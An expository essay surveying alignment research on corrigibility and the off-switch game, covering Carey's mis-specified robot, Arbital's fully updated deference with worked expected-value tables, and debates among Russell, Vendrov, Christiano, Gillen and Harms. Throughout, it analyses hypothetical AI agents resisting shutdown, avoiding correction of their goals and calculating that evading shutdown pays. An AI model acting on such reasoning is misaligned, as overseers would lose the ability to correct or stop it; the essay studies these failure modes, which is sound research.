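So far the robot's model of the human has been sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when it isn't. The off-switch game is based on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a general framework in which a robot learns a human's goals by watching and interacting with her. Carey's robot knows the formula for the human's utility except for one number, $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can follow a cautious plan worth 1 or a bold plan worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The human knows $\theta$ and gives orders.

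In one run out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot's formula for the bold plan is $2+52\theta$. The robot believes the bold plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both beat the cautious plan, so nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice. It starts the bold plan whatever the human orders, and continues even when she tells it to shut down, which is worth 0. If $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50. This happens in 5% of runs, and the loss averages 2.5 per run over all runs, more than she can make up in the others.

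The human in this example can be perfectly rational, and the robot is still unsure about $\theta$. The example violates the assumption that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility follow from a correct formula. Because of the sign error, the robot assigns zero probability to the bold plan being worse than shutting down. It is like Rob in the bottom row of the hotel table, except that its confidence is mistaken.

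Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now order the cautious plan and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the order takes effect if it can find a route around it, and the loss of 50 returns.

### Should the agent always obey?

Defenders of moral uncertainty can reply that disobedience is sometimes the right policy. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence and acts on its best estimate of what the human wants. If its model is correct, the second robot never does worse on average than the first, and it does better whenever the human is less than perfectly rational, with the largest advantage when the human's judgment is poor. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that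 are actually best.

Constant deference also has a practical drawback. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that is safe but almost useless because it asks whether to shut itself off before it picks up a mug or touches a couch cushion. They suggest that people may prefer a "near-corrigible" assistant that asks only when it has real doubts, if those doubts are well calibrated. They also show that the original guarantee breaks easily. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that proposes a bad action and hears "shut off" learns that the action is bad, but it stays on because it may have a better one to propose. Giving the human a separate "wait" command solves that problem.

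Thorstad makes a stronger case for deference when the stakes are high. People seldom ask a useful machine to shut down for no reason, so a request is credible evidence that something may be going badly wrong. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it goes well and −100,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000. The plan's expected value is about 9. If an urgent request to stop raises the chance to one in 1,000, the expected value falls to about −90, so the agent now prefers to shut down. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects agents to resist in such cases has to assume that they will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and has to defend that assumption.

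This is a good answer to Neth's hotel example, where Rob ignores Alice partly because a bad booking does so little harm. It works less well for Carey's robot, whose only goal is the human's utility and whose only error is one wrong sign. The robot assumes that the human almost always gives the best order and otherwise picks one at random. Under its formula, shutting down is never best, so it can only explain a shutdown order as a slip, and the order tells it nothing about danger. Repeating the order wouldn't help, because the robot would count each repetition as another slip.

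A wrong prior can have the same effect as a wrong formula. Neth grants that overruling Alice can be reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. With a strange prior, the same reasoning might lead an AI to carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange, without asking anyone. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human values correctly. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, and Neth presumes that this is just as hard. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that the agent is uncertain only about which utility function the human has, not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent her values. In terms of the three tests, the agent has a positive reason to accept correction, but that reason doesn't cover errors in its meta-utility function $M$.

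In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to, which did much less harm. They therefore recommend models that include too much rather than too little. They also recommend that the robot obey every order for a trial period and test whether its model would have led it to follow those orders. If the match is poor, the robot keeps obeying.

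The check depends on the robot describing the human's actions correctly. In Carey's example, a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It repeatedly sees the human choose the good action, predicts her choices perfectly, passes the check and then performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown instructions forever. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module that people can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible within the CIRL framework. The robot would also need an incentive to leave the module in place, one that holds even when the robot is wrong about what people want.

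## Why the reason to defer can disappear once the agent has learned

In the off-switch game, the robot can find out what the human wants only by proposing an action and waiting for her answer. Outside the game, an agent could also read what people write, watch what they do and ask them questions, while keeping them away from the switch. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable agent would prefer to do this. An agent is fully updated when it has inferred everything about its goals that its meta-utility function $M$ allows it to infer from the evidence it can get. It then believes people have nothing left to teach it, so it sees no further reason to defer to them.

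### The sixth option

In Arbital's example, an agent considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and at first finds them equally likely. They conflict, so no single outcome is close to the best for all three. Under $M$, whichever function is right, people left to themselves will achieve fairly good outcomes by its standard.

The agent comes to favor $U_1$ and starts acting on it. Then it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. They wouldn't do that if $U_1$ were right, so the agent rules out $U_1$ and splits its belief evenly between $U_2$ and $U_3$. Arbital leaves the payoffs as symbols, so suppose that a perfect result is worth 1 if it serves the right goal and 0 if it serves the wrong one, that a mixed plan divides the value, and that people would achieve 0.6 on their own after a shutdown.

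| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$ | 0.5 |
| Switch to $U_3$ | 0.5 |
| Pursue an even mixture of $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave matters to people | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people until 95% sure, then act | 0.95 |

If it had only the first five options, the agent would accept shutdown. In symbols, it prefers shutdown to its own best guess whenever

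$$0.5\,U_2(u_M)+0.5\,U_3(u_M)<0.5\,U_2(v_2)+0.5\,U_3(v_3)$$

Here $u_M$ is the best outcome the agent can reach by acting on its present mixture of beliefs, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the outcomes people would reach if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. People don't have to be as capable as the agent, because they would aim at the right goal while the agent would have to guess. With a thousand equally likely goals in complete conflict, a guess is worth 0.001 on average, and people only need to do better than that. The argument fails if the goals are easy to combine. An agent unsure whether the right goal is paperclips or staples could fill half the universe with each, which would probably score better on average than anything people would do.

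The sixth option is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Adding more candidate goals lowers the value of guessing, but it doesn't make shutdown more competitive with this option as long as the agent can still become 95% sure. Even a one-in-ten chance of evading shutdown makes an attempt worth 0.635, compared with 0.6 for shutdown, if a failed attempt carries no penalty and still leads to shutdown. Shutdown beats a successful escape only if the agent's studies would leave it less than 60% sure, or if staying on lowers the expected value by more than 0.35. Both seem less likely the more capable the agent is.

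The agent can have a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. When it picks the sixth option, it doesn't know whether it will end up pursuing $U_2$ or $U_3$. It only has to predict that it will know later, and that a shutdown now would keep it from using that knowledge. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent will resist from the start, as if it had a fixed goal, and suggests that human-level foresight, or perhaps less, would probably be enough. So an agent that keeps asking people what they want may still be unwilling to let them stop it.

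Stuart Russell disputes this step in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Scott Alexander published in the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell treats "keep observing" as one more action that the robot can propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with the robot going ahead. If it might do harm, perhaps because the robot is blocking a train track, the robot will ask first and let the human refuse. This is a good reply when $M$ is sound. But in Arbital's example, the programmers are already on their way to the button, and stopping the agent would be a loss of 0.35 under every goal it still considers possible. The agent can only attribute their decision to error, much as Carey's robot does with a shutdown order.

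### When the rule itself is wrong

If $M$ leads to what people really value, the agent's resistance does little harm. Arbital says that programmers with such a rule could let the agent improve itself as fast as it liked. They would only have to tell it true facts, such as that the universe is fragile, and it would see that it should be careful while still learning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible". It would prevent people from shutting it down, which the commenter thinks would be fine.

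$M$ is probably wrong. Arbital says that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for a rule that would lead to human values. Astral Codex Ten imagines an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It doesn't know the color, so its makers argue that it should let them shut it down, since they will at least get the color right. The agent instead asks them for the color, learns that it is red, kills everyone, and makes red paperclips. It does this even though it was unsure of its goal, knew that people had the answer, and listened to them.

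Soares and colleagues gave a similar example in 2015, in which programmers build an agent to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans. They assume that if it does something alarming, they can simply tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent doesn't know what satisfies people, so it has a reason to study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people by turning it off. It may learn from their protests that they are unhappy at the moment, which a better drug would fix, but it can't learn from anything they say that inner satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure.

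The programmers might then try to replace $M$ with a rule that doesn't count drugged satisfaction. But the agent would judge the new rule by $M$, as the paperclip maximizer judges a new goal by its current one, and would resist the change because people would end up less satisfied.

How much this matters depends partly on the size of the mistake. Alexander argues that the agent would resist in the same way even if its final goal differed from the human one by only 1%, or 0.1%. Russell answers that people who got 99.9% of the value a perfect agent would provide would still be far better off than they could be on their own. Yudkowsky expects a larger mistake. He thinks that with any rule anyone can now state, the agent will stop looking for evidence while its average guess is still far from human values, and that maximizing this average would destroy everything people care about.

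### Keeping the agent uncertain

One possible repair is to keep the agent from ever becoming sure. In the six-option example, the agent defers only if what people do after a shutdown depends on which goal is right and if no action it could take now would serve all the remaining goals well. Arbital considers several ways to keep the agent uncertain, and each violates one of these conditions.

Making the agent believe that it can never learn whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is right conflicts with the first condition. If people would build one kind of world under $U_2$ and another under $U_3$, the agent can learn which is right by watching what they build. If it can't tell by watching them, it has no reason to think they would aim at the right goal.

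The second condition fails if the designers instead make human behavior uninformative, so that people would do the same thing whichever goal was right. If a single human plan scores 0.6 under both $U_2$ and $U_3$, the agent could carry out that plan itself, and its best present option would be worth at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. A more capable agent could probably find something better, so it would gain nothing by shutting down.

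The third possibility is uncertainty that has no connection with human behavior and that no observation can resolve. The agent then has no reason to defer, because nothing people do or know bears on the question. It also stops behaving like an uncertain agent. If its probabilities for $U_2$ and $U_3$ stay at one half forever, its expected utility for any action $a$ is

$$0.5\,E[U_2;a]+0.5\,E[U_3;a]=E[0.5\,U_2+0.5\,U_3;\,a]$$

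The right side is the expected value of one fixed function, the average of the two. An agent certain of this average would rank every action the same way as the uncertain agent, so it would resist shutdown in the same situations.

*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concludes that an agent's caution depends on how much it still expects to learn, not on uncertainty as such. The post measures this by how far the agent expects its beliefs to move over a given number of further steps, and cites a theorem that the expected movement shrinks to zero fairly quickly as the agent acts and observes. Designers could try to slow the learning, but they would then be relying on the agent to remain bad at learning about human behavior.

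### Whether this counts against moral uncertainty

Ivan Vendrov has argued that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to making agents uncertain about human values. He points out that Arbital's agent assigns zero probability to the true human utility function. Supporters of the approach would agree that this is a fatal mistake, but it lies in the agent's starting beliefs and should be treated separately. Suppose instead that the true function is among the three. If the agent refuses to shut down because it expects to do better by that function than people would, it may be right, and then shutting it down would be bad for people by their own standard. If it is wrong, it has made a factual error, and more capable agents should make fewer of those.

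Vendrov concedes that an agent could be very capable and still hold false beliefs. Developers may select systems more for getting things done than for being right, and keeping an agent's beliefs accurate may take too many resources to be competitive. He considers this a real problem, but one that has little to do with deference.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that this leaves out why people wanted corrigibility. Uncertainty doesn't make an agent corrigible once it has seen all the evidence, so somebody still has to design a way of learning values that gives the right answer in the end. Many researchers think this is extremely hard, and they hoped corrigibility would keep people safe even if the learning went wrong, so for them Vendrov has set aside the problem they need help with. Another commenter added that what the agent counts as an error depends partly on $M$, so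 it won't discover the error by becoming more intelligent.

Vendrov's argument seems correct if the agent's starting beliefs include the truth and its way of learning leads it to that truth. Christiano asks what happens otherwise, which is also the case the hard problem concerns. Their views ended up fairly close. Vendrov thought the remaining difference might be about teaching, since it would be clearer to tell people directly that learning values from flawed human behavior is hard. Christiano allowed that uncertainty could still be useful if the agent is far from having learned everything. He reported Russell's hope that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best available account of human values is always good enough, and found it mostly plausible as a brief stopgap.

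Others think that critics are asking too much. One commenter under Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that no rational learner would let people change its mind forever. If they keep contradicting themselves, it should eventually conclude that they are confused or lying. But the commenter holds that well-founded objections will always persuade it. If the agent sees frightened, clear-headed people trying to shut it down, and its theories put the chance of this at one in a billion, it should suspect that those theories have left something out and look for new ones. Roger Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* starts from a similarly hopeful premise, that an AI built to learn human values will converge on them if it begins close enough.

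This reply works only if the protest surprises the agent. The agent in the drug example can predict that people will fight it, so their resistance gives it no reason to look for a new theory. Gillen answers that such a learner behaves corrigibly for a while and then stops, whereas corrigibility is supposed to last even when the designers have made mistakes.

### A doubt that survives learning

Arbital discusses whether the agent could share its makers' belief about it. Such an agent would infer from an attempted shutdown that its conclusions about its goal will be worse than theirs, even after it has taken in all the evidence. But an ordinary reasoner would update on the attempted shutdown and then trust its new conclusion. To keep deferring, it would need some reason to expect that conclusion to be wrong too.

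Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory, has a similar structure. You must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Deciding to stay is evidence that Death is waiting in Damascus, so you ought to flee, but deciding to flee is evidence that Death is waiting in Aleppo. Taking the warning into account doesn't help, because Death has already allowed for that. A corrigible agent would likewise have to believe that whatever it concludes about its goal will be wrong, even after it allows for this belief. Unlike the person in the puzzle, it would have one good choice, which is to shut down. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle well, but according to Arbital, it is unclear whether any of them produces reasoning that designers could use.

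The doubt would also have to be selective, since an agent that distrusted all its conclusions could do nothing useful. Gillen compares the agent to a utilitarian who tries to follow general rules instead of judging each act by its results. A utilitarian who fully trusts their own judgment will do better by dropping the rules, so they will keep the rules only if that trust never becomes complete. Gillen says it is easy to write a toy set of beliefs in which certain doubts never fade, but that building such doubts into a realistic reasoner, which must become confident about nearly everything else, would be an impressive achievement.

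*The Veto Variable* distinguishes an agent's doubt about its goal from doubt about its skill in pursuing it. An agent that has learned everything about its goal could still have a reason to defer if it doubts its skill, because it may value human oversight as a way to catch its mistakes. But this reason weakens as the agent's skill improves, and it applies only to failures to achieve what $M$ recommends.

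### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms has proposed a design in which the agent's deference doesn't depend on its staying uncertain about what people want. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this design to foundation models. The agent's overriding objective would be to empower certain people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. An agent that serves its best estimate of what people want no longer needs their guidance once the estimate is good enough. Harms's agent is meant to keep leaving decisions to its principals however well it knows them, because taking control away from them would violate its own goal.

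As Harms described the idea to Wiblin, developers would reward a model for things like being willing to shut itself down or give up power, and would not train it to have any moral values. He accepts that this makes misuse a serious danger. If the principals ordered a biological weapon, the agent would check repeatedly that they understood the consequences and then build it. But he expects corrigibility to be a simpler target than human values. He also expects it to be more forgiving, because a nearly corrigible agent would help its principals correct its remaining faults until, after many rounds, it became fully corrigible.

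Gillen's main objection is to this last step. Harms's version drops the agent's understanding that it may be flawed and relies on the principals to find the flaws, but they can repair only what they can detect. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test a ship on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI faces the equivalent of that storm after it has done years of research, improved itself and thought hard about its own motives. Retraining it whenever it misbehaves may remove the fault or only teach it to pass the test. The agent also has an incentive to let its principals make certain mistakes, and only its aversion to manipulating them counters that incentive. One commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, which might give developers time to notice a similar change in an AI. Gillen agreed that this could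 sometimes work, but expects many such changes to be too fast or too messy to catch.

Harms has since accepted much of this criticism and has also withdrawn the formula he had proposed for measuring a principal's power. The formula scored how well things would turn out if the agent followed the principal's choices, then subtracted the score of a baseline. In the baseline, the principal acted on the values they really held, but the formula scored the result by some other set of values. Because the baseline score was subtracted, the agent could raise its total by making the baseline outcome terrible by nearly everyone's standards. People normally act on the values they hold, so the baseline was also the situation the agent was most likely to meet, and the agent would ruin the world in it. Harms still prefers corrigibility as a target because he thinks people are more likely to recover from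 narrowly missing it than from narrowly missing human values.

Harms also doubts that the approach works for a superintelligence, whose principals would be like a preschooler who wants to check an adult's plans but can't really do so. Peter McCluskey replies in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026) that a corrigible AI would develop fairly naturally into a superintelligence that roughly shares its principals' values. That would make their inability to check its plans less dangerous. But if they found a mistake in those values, they could correct it only if the AI still left such decisions to them.
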